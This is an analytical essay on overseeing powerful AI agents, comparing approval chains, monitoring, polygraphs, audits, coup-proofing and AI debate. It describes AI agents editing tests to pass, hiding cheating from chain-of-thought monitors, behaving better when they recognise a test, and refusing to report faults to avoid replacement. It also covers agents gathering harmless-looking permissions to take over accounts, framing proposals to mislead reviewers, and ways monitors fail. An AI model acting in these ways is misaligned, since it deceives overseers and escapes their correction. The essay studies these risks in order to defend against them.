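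Sagan also argued that people slack off when they know that others are checking, and that organisations take more risks when they feel better protected. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, applied the point about slacking to NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviewing the spacecraft, and Norman suspected that fewer would have done better. That may be right, but the reviewers might instead have missed the fault because they all worked from the same documents, in which case a smaller group would have missed it too.

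Whether adding guards improves security depends on how much each guard slacks as a result. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes Sagan's illustration, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop an attack, two guards stop 84% of attacks, five stop 56%, and six stop none because each guard's effectiveness has fallen to zero.

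Bunn replied that a small change in the assumption gives a very different answer. If each added guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value, instead of by 15 points, five guards stop about 92% of attacks and the total never collapses. He thought this more plausible because experienced organisations employ large guard forces. He added that guards who feel hopelessly outnumbered may run away, and that a larger force has enough people to apply a two-person rule to its own members.

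Neither of them had data on how strong these effects are. At a Stanford panel transcribed in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan recalled that their exchange had made both of them realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats. In a computer simulation by Ghaffarzadegan, security rose at first as a facility hired guards, then fell as infiltrators got in faster than the facility could vet people. But the simulation assumed Sagan's hypotheses, so it mainly shows that they are coherent.

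The risk of adding a person to an approval process depends on what that person can do. A guard has weapons and access to the building, so a bad guard is a new danger. An extra reviewer who can only refuse proposals adds delay and may lead the others to review less carefully, but cannot approve anything alone. An organisation that adds AI reviewers should therefore give them a veto and as little access as possible.

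### Panels of language models

AI reviewers may not slack as human reviewers do, but different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, covering 71 models, pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. On another, covering 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% from guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors than average, but so did accurate models from different companies.

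Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. They also asked models to judge one another's answers without an answer key, and the judges were too generous to models that resembled them. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of those from a Llama model, made by Meta. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

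These studies measured pairs of models, while an organisation needs to know what a whole panel is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was equivalent to, using a standard formula from survey statistics:

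effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges, and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges gave 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would give fewer than 2.6 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

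Choosing one judge from each developer did not help, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. On this and two similar tests, groups of ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because human opinion also defined the right answers and many of the sentences were ambiguous. But the models did no better on a test with definite answers, where nine judges were again worth about two votes.

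The majority verdict was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single model. A later benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84% while the best single model scored 91%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Majority voting is a poor guide to layered approval, because in a hierarchy one refusal is enough to stop a proposal. Kohli's figures look considerably better under that rule. The best single model was wrong on 282 of the 1,000 items, while the panel agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for only about 29. However, the judges disagreed on 681 items, and someone would have had to examine those. On Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer 98% of the time, although a reviewer would still have had to work out which one. Models with correlated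 errors can therefore be useful for flagging possible mistakes even when they add little to a vote.

A check that uses different evidence might help more than another model. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that measures of average independence overlook such checks, because such a check's value may lie in a few cases where one vote changes the result. It mentions a system that runs a logic-checking program when five language models split three to two. The program will presumably miss some errors too, but they are unlikely to be the same ones the models miss.

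Besides making honest mistakes, reviewers could share bad aims if their developers trained them in similar ways. Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for training AI systems to behave well, or keeping them that way, against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that only pretends to be well-behaved during training. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's answers are all cheap and fit easily into current methods, but these three techniques were vulnerable to almost all the same conditions.

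Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge. This might expose a deceptive system, but it fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. Collusion doesn't affect it, but a model that learned to deceive early in training might fool it. Dung and Mai list both techniques as vulnerable to models that generalise dangerously from their training, so combining them still leaves that weakness. They ran no experiments and call their analysis exploratory, but it gives good reason to doubt that reviewers with similar training are independent, even if they have different names.

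### What a human approver needs

If the last stage of approval is a person, their review is a formality unless they have enough information to see the problem, enough time to think about it, and a power to refuse that they can actually use. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, linked errors of judgment to limits on information and time. People can extract only part of what matters from limited raw data, and doing so takes time and effort, while decisions often cannot wait. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly ask whether people trying to control AI systems can assess what the systems can do, recognise a dangerous process, and act while it is still possible to intervene.

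The power to refuse is the part of approval most likely to survive when the agent is faster and more capable than the approver, because software can enforce it, as when the bank requires a second credential for the £40,000 payment. For this to work, silence has to count as a refusal, because a busy approver could miss a deadline for objecting. But an approver with the formal power to refuse can't always use it. If a hospital can't run its operating theatres without an AI system's schedule, a manager who rejects the schedule has to cancel surgery. The manager needs a tolerable alternative, such as last week's schedule or staff who can write one by hand.

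An agent that makes 500 requests in an eight-hour day leaves a single approver less than a minute for each. The organisation can give the approver more time by making the agent wait, or by letting it make small decisions alone and reserving human attention for large ones. Either option works only if managers accept the delay. Norman observed that the most dedicated workers are the ones who bypass safety measures, for example by propping open locked doors, because the work is real to them and the danger is only a possibility. Someone who has approved 10,000 harmless requests in a row will probably feel the same about reading the next one closely. Some tasks leave no time for a human to approve each action. A system that defends a network against an automated attack may have to respond in seconds, so people can only approve its rules in advance.

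The information that reviewers receive is the most vulnerable part of the process, because the agent usually writes the case for its own proposal. It can mislead them without stating anything false, by choosing which risks to mention and which alternatives to compare. Adding reviewers doesn't solve this if they all read the same document, because it can mislead them all in the same way. They need some evidence that was not chosen by the agent, such as records from another source, tests that the reviewers designed, or a case against the proposal written by a different system. Only a few proposals can be reduced to a precise claim with a proof that is much easier to check than to produce. For example, if an agent supplies a proof that its software can never open two particular valves at once, a simple program can check the proof, and the approver only has to understand what it proves.

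An approver who lacks information can refuse whatever they don't understand. This is safe if doing nothing is safe, but it could mean giving up a great deal. If people can follow only one in ten of a superintelligent system's good proposals, this policy rejects the other nine, which a competitor with a laxer policy will accept. The approver would then face pressure to approve from their own employer as well as from the system's arguments, which may be unusually persuasive.

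### Small steps

Dividing a proposal into small, reversible stages eases the information problem, because reviewers can rely partly on results instead of the proposer's argument. Suppose an AI system proposes new control software for a water company's 100 pumping stations. The engineers may be unable to follow the code, but they can install it at one station for a month, then at ten, and then at the rest, instead of judging the whole plan from the system's description. If the software floods the first station, the other 99 still have the old controller, and the company can reinstall it at the first.

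Staged approval works if the harm appears early and on a small scale, while the old controllers are still available. The software might run well at one station and fail only when all 100 react to the same storm. A system that intended harm could also behave perfectly until the last stage, since it would gain little by acting earlier and would give people a chance to catch it.

Approval in stages can also mislead a company, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose the trials go well and the company lets the system run the pumps overnight. The night staff now have nothing to do, so the company dismisses them. Two years later, it stops servicing the manual valves that nobody has touched since they left. Each decision is sensible given the earlier ones and seems easy to reverse. But by the end, the company can't run its pumps without the system, a dependence no manager ever approved.

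Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar process for society as a whole, in which people permanently lose their influence through accumulated dependence rather than "a single decisive incident". They add that delegation alone does not prove this has happened, because people may still be able to replace the systems or revise the arrangement.

An agent with bad aims could deliberately make a series of requests that are harmless individually but dangerous together. It might ask for access to the staff directory, then for permission to send email, and some weeks later for the ability to reset forgotten passwords. Each request is routine for an office assistant, but the combined permissions might let the agent take over a colleague's account. If a different person reviewed each request, all three could correctly judge the one they saw to be harmless, so making each reviewer more careful would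 not help.

The remedy is for a reviewer to ask, before granting a new permission, what the system could do with it in combination with everything it already has. The water company could also run its pumps by hand for one weekend a year, which would reveal the lost staff and the stuck valves even if nobody understood the software. But a rehearsal only tests the kind of dependence somebody has thought of. The number of combinations also grows quickly, with thirty permissions making 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. A computer can check all of these against a list of known dangers, but a superintelligent system might find a dangerous combination that is not on the list.

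## Monitoring conduct and internal state

Approvers will miss some dangerous requests, so organisations also monitor agents' conduct and internal state while they work. A bank monitors a trader's conduct when it reviews his transactions, and his internal state when his manager asks why he has started drinking at lunch.

Conduct is usually better evidence of wrongdoing than a person's condition, but it may come too late. A missile officer's misconduct might last a few seconds, leaving an overseer very little time to respond. Warning signs in a person's condition can appear months earlier, although most people who show them never do anything wrong.

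### The Personnel Reliability Program

The American missile force monitors both the conduct and the internal state of its launch officers. Other crews watch for an unauthorised launch vote, while the Personnel Reliability Program tracks whether the officers are fit for the job. The Department of Defense set out the main rules in its manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), which it amended in 2022. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) adds that service's own guidance.

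The programme's scrutiny of people depends on their access to weapons. Missile crew members hold "critical" positions, crane operators who move weapons hold less demanding "controlled" ones, and a cook with no access needs no certification. Before candidates take up a certified post, a certifying official reads their personnel file, checks their background investigation and interviews them. Medical staff review their health records, and they must take a drug test. The official looks for emotional stability, sound judgment and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".

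Evaluation continues after certification. Investigators repeat the background check every five years, and people in some command-and-control posts face random polygraph tests. Members must also report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. For example, an officer who starts taking a strong painkiller may have to stop nuclear duties until they finish the medication.

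The official can suspend someone for up to three months, and extend the suspension to a year, without starting to revoke the certification. Revocation requires written reasons and a second official's review. This arrangement suits weak evidence because a mistaken suspension does much less harm than a mistaken revocation. But the programme still relies heavily on members reporting themselves and their friends, and someone planning a crime has strong reason not to.

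### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records bodily responses, such as heart rate, while a person answers questions, and an examiner judges from the charts whether the person is lying. The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for nuclear weapons laboratories, sponsored a scientific review of the method, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The review gives the example of an agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The agency can set the test to catch most of the spies or to accuse few loyal employees.

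| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

On the sensitive setting, 1,606 people fail, and only 8 of them, about one in 200, are spies. The strict setting passes nearly all the loyal employees, but it also passes 8 of the 10 spies.

The trouble comes from the base rate, which is how common spies are before anyone takes the test. The odds that a randomly chosen employee is a spy are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. A failed test changes those odds as follows:

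odds after failing = odds before × (share of spies who fail ÷ share of loyal employees who fail)

On the sensitive setting, 80% of spies and 16% of loyal employees fail. Failing therefore multiplies the odds that an employee is a spy by 0.80 ÷ 0.16 = 5, raising them from 1:999 to 5:999, or about 1:200. The employee is still almost certainly innocent because spies are so rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 employees were spies, the same test would fail 800 spies and about 1,440 loyal employees, so more than a third of the suspects would be guilty. With only ten spies, a test that caught eight of them could fail no more than eight loyal employees if at least half of the suspects were to be guilty.

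The example favors the polygraph. The committee assumed better accuracy than the evidence supported. It also assumed that no spy was trying to beat the test, according to *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a statement by the committee's chair (Fienberg, 2002). All 57 studies behind the committee's accuracy estimates concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. It is much easier to ask whether someone took a particular file yesterday than whether they have ever revealed a secret. An honest person's fear of not being believed can also produce responses that examiners associate with lying.

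The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. It accepted that the test probably deters some people and gets others to confess, but these effects depend on people believing that it works. As Fienberg put it, "In the long run, utility depends on validity." Bluffing would presumably work less well on an AI system that had read the research on its own monitors than on a nervous employee.

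Doctors also screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate follow-up test for patients who test positive. The National Research Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph, so it advised agencies that insisted on using it to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate. It also warned that too much faith in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other checks.

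### Roads and factories

Monitoring conduct avoids some of these problems, and economists have tested it in large field experiments. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with government money. Normally, a project had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose some villages to be told, before construction began, that auditors would definitely come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

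To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used. Some material goes missing even without theft, so he had first built test roads to measure the normal loss. He then used local prices and wages, collected by surveyors, to estimate what each road had cost, and compared that with what the village claimed to have spent.

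About 27.7% of reported road spending was missing in villages that were not promised an audit, and about 19.2% in villages that were. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain, because one of Olken's statistical methods gave a reduction of 4.8 percentage points instead of 8.5. When he included smaller projects built alongside the roads, the reduction was about 9 points by every method.

Even when an audit was certain, nearly a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. The auditors found faults in 90% of the villages, but most, such as missing receipts, embarrassed officials without proving theft. Officials also seem to have switched to favours that the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in the others.

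Olken also tried having villagers do the monitoring. Sending hundreds of invitations per village raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but had little effect on the total amount missing. The invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because workers had a personal reason to check those.

The auditors in Indonesia worked for the central government, but in the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories chose and paid their own auditors, who measured emissions and reported them to the regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that an audit often cost less than proper measurements would have. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the legal limit, while independent engineers who measured the same factories found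 that 59% did.

Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a random half, they assigned the auditors, paid them a flat fee from a central fund and had engineers secretly recheck 20% of the readings. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. False reports that a pollutant was within the limit fell by about 80%, from roughly 29% of readings to 5%. The plants in this half then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

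Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. This makes it unlikely that the reform succeeded merely by bringing in more honest people. However, Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from ending the plants' power to choose and pay their auditors and how much from the rechecks or the accuracy pay.

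Both experiments measured something that the monitored people could not easily change afterwards. Altering the receipts, for example, does not change how much gravel is in a road. The overseers also knew what a good road or a clean chimney was, whereas overseers of a much more capable agent might not know what counts as good work.

### Warning signs that nobody acted on

Monitoring can also fail after someone has noticed the problem. Bunn and Sagan collected examples in their 2014 guide to insider threats for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The worst involved Major Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and supervisors for years, yet all his formal evaluations were positive.

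Hasan's superiors had reasons to do nothing. Removing an officer took a lot of work, the army needed psychiatrists, and he was about to transfer to another base. Each base kept its own detailed files on officers and destroyed them when the officer left. A counterterrorism office in San Diego had found his emails to a suspected terrorist. A second office, in Washington, looked only at his positive evaluations and decided that the emails were research. Each office thought the other was following his later messages.

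The guide also describes Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and was later arrested in Yemen over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. He had told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required them to report this, but apparently none of them did.

According to one study that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97% of insiders who sabotaged their employers' computer systems had already worried a supervisor or colleague. But the study started with known saboteurs, so it does not show how many other employees had worried somebody and then done nothing wrong. If there were hundreds of them for every saboteur, a manager who acted on every worry would mostly be acting against innocent people, which is also the problem with the polygraph.

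False alarms also wear down the people who have to respond to them. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 nuclear facility in Tennessee and hammered on a building that stored weapons-grade uranium. Guards inside heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work. The protesters had already set off several alarms, but a new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards would have used to check the alarms had been broken for months.

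### Testing the monitor

Somebody has to make sure that the monitors are paying attention. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) showed how to do this even when only the monitor knows whether they looked. Rahman's 2010 draft explains the idea with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. Bob can invent a mismatch if she pays him extra for finding one, and he can skip the count if she pays him the same whatever he reports.

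Ann solves this by taking money out of the till on some nights without telling Bob. She pays him on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none.

Suppose Ann takes money on one night in ten. If she paid Bob the same for every correct report, he could report no mismatch every night and be right 90% of the time. In Rahman's scheme, she pays more for the rarer answer when it is correct. She could pay 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 units for correctly reporting no mismatch and 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 units for correctly reporting one. Bob would then earn an average of 1 unit a night by always giving either answer, but 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 units by counting the money. He will count if the extra unit is worth more to him than avoiding the effort.

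Organisations already use planted violations. American airport security, for example, shows screeners fake images of bombs on their X-ray machines. Such tests can also reveal faults in trusted equipment. Bunn and Sagan describe a security expert who took a radioactive sample through a detector five times. The detector missed it three times, although the manufacturer had been confident that it would work.

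If an AI system monitors other AI systems, its developer can similarly mix known violations into the records and count how many it catches. This takes little effort and seems clearly worth doing. But the monitor must not be able to tell the planted cases from real ones, and Rahman notes that the scheme fails if the worker tips the monitor off. People can also plant only violations they can think of, so a monitor that catches every planted case may still miss one that only a superintelligent system would devise.

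### Reading a model's reasoning

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for treating a powerful AI system as an untrusted insider. Monitoring is a large part of the plan. As with people, developers can watch an AI system's conduct, such as the files it opens and the commands it runs. They can also look for signs of what it is about to do.

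A monitor can read the model's written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a program until it passes a set of tests. The agent might write that the bug is difficult and that it could edit the tests instead. A person or another model reading this could stop the agent before it changed anything. A monitor that saw only the result would see that the program passed and could miss that the agent had edited the tests.

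In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had one model monitor an agent's reasoning during training on programming tasks. It caught far more cheating than a monitor that saw only the agent's actions. They then penalised the agent for reasoning that the monitor flagged. With enough of this training, the agent still cheated but no longer stated its intention in its reasoning. Shah and colleagues likewise warn that using a monitor's verdicts in training could teach a system to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

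A model may also leave things out of its reasoning when nobody has trained it to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

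Hints on easy questions may not be representative, since a model can use one without needing to write anything down. A long, complicated plan probably depends more on written steps. Even so, finding a harmful plan is much more useful than finding nothing. The models in both studies are also old, and newer models may reveal more or less of what affects their answers.

### Looking inside the model

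Instead of reading a model's written reasoning, developers can examine the calculations that produce it. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers refer to as the model's internal activity. Researchers can record all of these numbers, but they are not labeled with what they represent. The introduction to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's collection of research on the subject, says of modern language models, "Nobody really knows how they work internally."

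A fairly simple tool for interpreting the numbers is a probe. Researchers collect activations from examples they have already labelled, such as honest and dishonest answers, and look for a pattern that separates the two. The probe then gives each new answer a score:

score = *w* · *a* + *b*

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights that the probe learned from the examples, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

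The threshold creates the same trade-off as the polygraph's sensitive and strict settings. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a probe catches 80% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The probe would raise 80 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones each day. If each alarm took two minutes to check, checking them all would require about 42 people working eight hours a day. The company could have a second AI system check the alarms first, but that would help less if it made the same mistakes as the probe.

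A probe can also pick up the wrong thing, much as a polygraph picks up fear. One trained on dishonest answers might respond to any text about lying, including a detective story. Unlike polygraph examiners, researchers can investigate this by strengthening or weakening the pattern inside the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model behaved well but sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers weakened the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some of them. Its good results had therefore depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, calls this work influential in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, where he argues for judging interpretability research by how well it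 does on testable safety problems in current models.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team would concentrate on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into ordinary text were more promising, and some of Anthropic's production monitors are already based on them. But the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

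This is quite strong evidence about the current state of the field, because it comes from a company that builds these tools and has good reason to want them to work. It supports using the tools as one of several checks. Overseers may also trust a translation into fluent English more than a raw score, even though the translation can be just as wrong.

### What copying and replaying add

In some ways, an AI system is much easier to monitor than a person. Nobody could rerun Hasan's years in the army to find out which comment his supervisors should have taken seriously, but a developer can save a model, put it back in exactly the same situation and change one detail at a time. If an agent refuses to report a fault when told the report would lead to its replacement, the developer can remove the sentence about replacement and see whether the agent then reports the fault.

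Copies also change the polygraph problem. A workforce of 10,000 could plausibly include ten spies because people have different loyalties. If a company runs 10,000 copies of one model, a hidden aim is more likely to be present in all of them or in none, although different instructions may bring it out in only some. The company can therefore put all its effort into examining one copy, which it could never do for every employee. But it will find it harder to know beforehand how suspicious to be, because there is no long record of similar models to provide a base rate.

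Replaying also helps with rare misconduct, up to a point. If a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no misconduct, the true rate in such situations is probably below about 1 in 1,000. This follows from the usual rule of thumb that the upper limit, with 95% confidence, is 3 divided by the number of tests. But a rate of 1 in 1,000 could still mean 1,000 harmful acts in a million such situations. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in tests as it does at work, which the Sonnet 4.5 result calls into question.

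Secret checks on real work are one way around this. Olken's engineers dug up the road that the villagers used, so nobody could build well for the test and badly elsewhere. A company can similarly pick some of an agent's finished tasks at random and examine them thoroughly. Even an agent that expects these checks has to behave well on every task to be safe, provided it cannot tell which ones the company will pick. This works only if the agent cares about getting caught, and only for harm that an examiner can recognise and that the company can still repair or survive.

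The company must then decide how to respond to an alarm. The nuclear programme's temporary suspensions are a good model, because the evidence from a probe or a line of reasoning will often be too weak to prove anything. But suspending an AI system is more disruptive than suspending one officer. If every copy might share the fault, the company may have to stop all of them, and it will be reluctant to do so unless it has another way to get the work done.

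Monitoring a superintelligent system's internal state has one major advantage over monitoring its conduct. Overseers might be unable to tell whether a drug or piece of software the system designed is harmful, but if the system knows that it is, that knowledge may show up in its internal activity. An accurate probe for deception could then warn overseers about a plan they did not understand. Researchers, though, have to train and check the probe on lies that people can identify. It might work equally well on lies that people can't identify, or the system might represent those differently, and overseers would have no labelled examples with which to find out. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the capability gap widens, and leave the new risks from superintelligence to future work.

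## Overseers with opposed interests

An overseer who could never find the flaw in a design may recognise it easily once somebody points it out. A second expert whose interests oppose the designer's has a reason to search for the flaw. Courts rely on this arrangement when a judge has to settle a dispute between people who know far more about the subject than the judge does.

### Page 212

Suppose a car park collapses and its owner sues the firm that designed it. The firm's engineer testifies that the beams could carry twice the expected load, and hands over 300 pages of calculations. The judge, who has no training in engineering, could read every page and still not know whether the testimony is true. But the owner has also hired an engineer, who shows that the calculation on page 212 assumes a grade of steel the builder never bought. The judge can check this just by comparing one line with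 an invoice.

Finding that line took expertise and probably weeks of work, while checking it takes a few minutes. The judge does not need to trust either engineer, but the owner's engineer must be able to find the error and reduce it to something a layperson can check. The engineer also needs a reason to look, which the auditors in Gujarat lacked while the factories paid them.

A competitive audit of software could work the same way. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine one AI system writing a large change to a program while a second looks for faults in it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends the function step by step, and the reviewer attacks one step, which relies on a third-party library. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that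 the company runs a different version from the one documented. A human can check the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

### Rival armies

Rulers who fear a military coup have tried, on a large scale, to check the army with forces whose interests oppose its own. A president cannot outfight the army, but can set up a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia that reports to the government separately from the army. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. One of them, Erica De Bruin, describes it in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* as one of the most common ways rulers try to prevent coups.

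De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested whether counterbalancing works, using 16 case studies and data on many countries' security forces over time. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, but these rulers did not face fewer attempts. Creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. De Bruin (2021) explains in *6+1 Questions* that her later book uses a dataset covering 110 countries over fifty years, which she compiled from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources.

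A rival force might stop a coup by fighting back or by making plotting harder, since commanders of separate forces rarely meet and cannot easily agree on a plan. In the 16 coup attempts that De Bruin examined, 12 of which failed, resistance mattered much more. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, members of a rival force have good reason to resist because a new military government might disband or demote them. They do not need to be loyal to the president. Madison hoped for something similar from ambitious officials.

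The increase in attempts is harder to interpret. De Bruin thinks that new forces anger the regular army, but she acknowledges that her data cannot rule out the possibility that rulers create new forces when they already expect a coup. The kind of force also seems to matter. The risk of coup attempts rose after rulers created militias or intelligence services, but new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. An armed rival to the army also makes a coup attempt more likely to become a civil war.

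Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, argued that dividing an army reduces the risk of a coup until there are about two equally strong forces, and that further division may raise it again. Their data for 1975 to 1999 supported this for coup attempts but not for their success, nearly the reverse of De Bruin's result. Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing*, cites an earlier study by Powell in which the number of ground forces had no significant effect on coup attempts or their success, although having paramilitary forces reduced both. Matthews (2025), in *If You’ll Be My Bodyguard*, found in data on coups from 1950 to 2017 that plotters were less likely to capture a leader who had a presidential guard. Gutmann wrote in a review of De Bruin's book that his own research had left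 him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

The evidence that rivals help to defeat coups is therefore reasonable but contested, and the evidence that they deter coups is weaker. A check that defeats most attempts without deterring any is very useful if a failed attempt does little harm and a successful one can be reversed, but much less reassuring if a single success would be permanent. An AI system might not resent a new rival as an army does, but it could still have a reason to act early if it expects to lose its best opportunity once the new overseer is working. In that case, the most dangerous time may be just before the overseer starts.

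A ruler also has to arm both forces, whereas AI systems can argue before a judge without access to anything else.

### A debate about a holiday

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a formal contest of this kind. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human reads the exchange and picks a winner, perhaps under instructions to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Developers would train the systems through many such debates. A trained system could then answer questions without a debate, since it would have learned to give answers that survive one.

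Irving and colleagues give the example of a judge who asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that express passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins.

The debaters could have told the judge about Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers, but each chose the point most likely to change the result, so a short exchange stands in for an enormous number of possible arguments. Alice also cannot switch to Hawaii halfway through, because Bob only had to show that somewhere was better than Alaska, and he did.

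Unlike opposing lawyers, the debaters choose what to argue and may both give the same answer, so neither has to defend a lie. But the proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say researchers must test in each setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one small test of debate, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, the judge identified 59.4% of digits. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Much of the improvement came from making the liar commit to one false digit at the start. When the liar could win with any wrong digit, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The test also favored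 the honest debater more than most arguments do, because a debater could choose a misleading pixel but could not fake one.

### Counting primes

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory different problems require. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, if the number of steps is the square of the length, a question of 100 symbols takes 10,000 steps. A procedure whose steps double with each added symbol is not polynomial, and the same question could take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, too many to finish in practice.

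PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting the prime numbers below some very large number. A computer can do this with little memory by testing one number at a time and keeping a running total, but there are far too many numbers for any judge to test them all.

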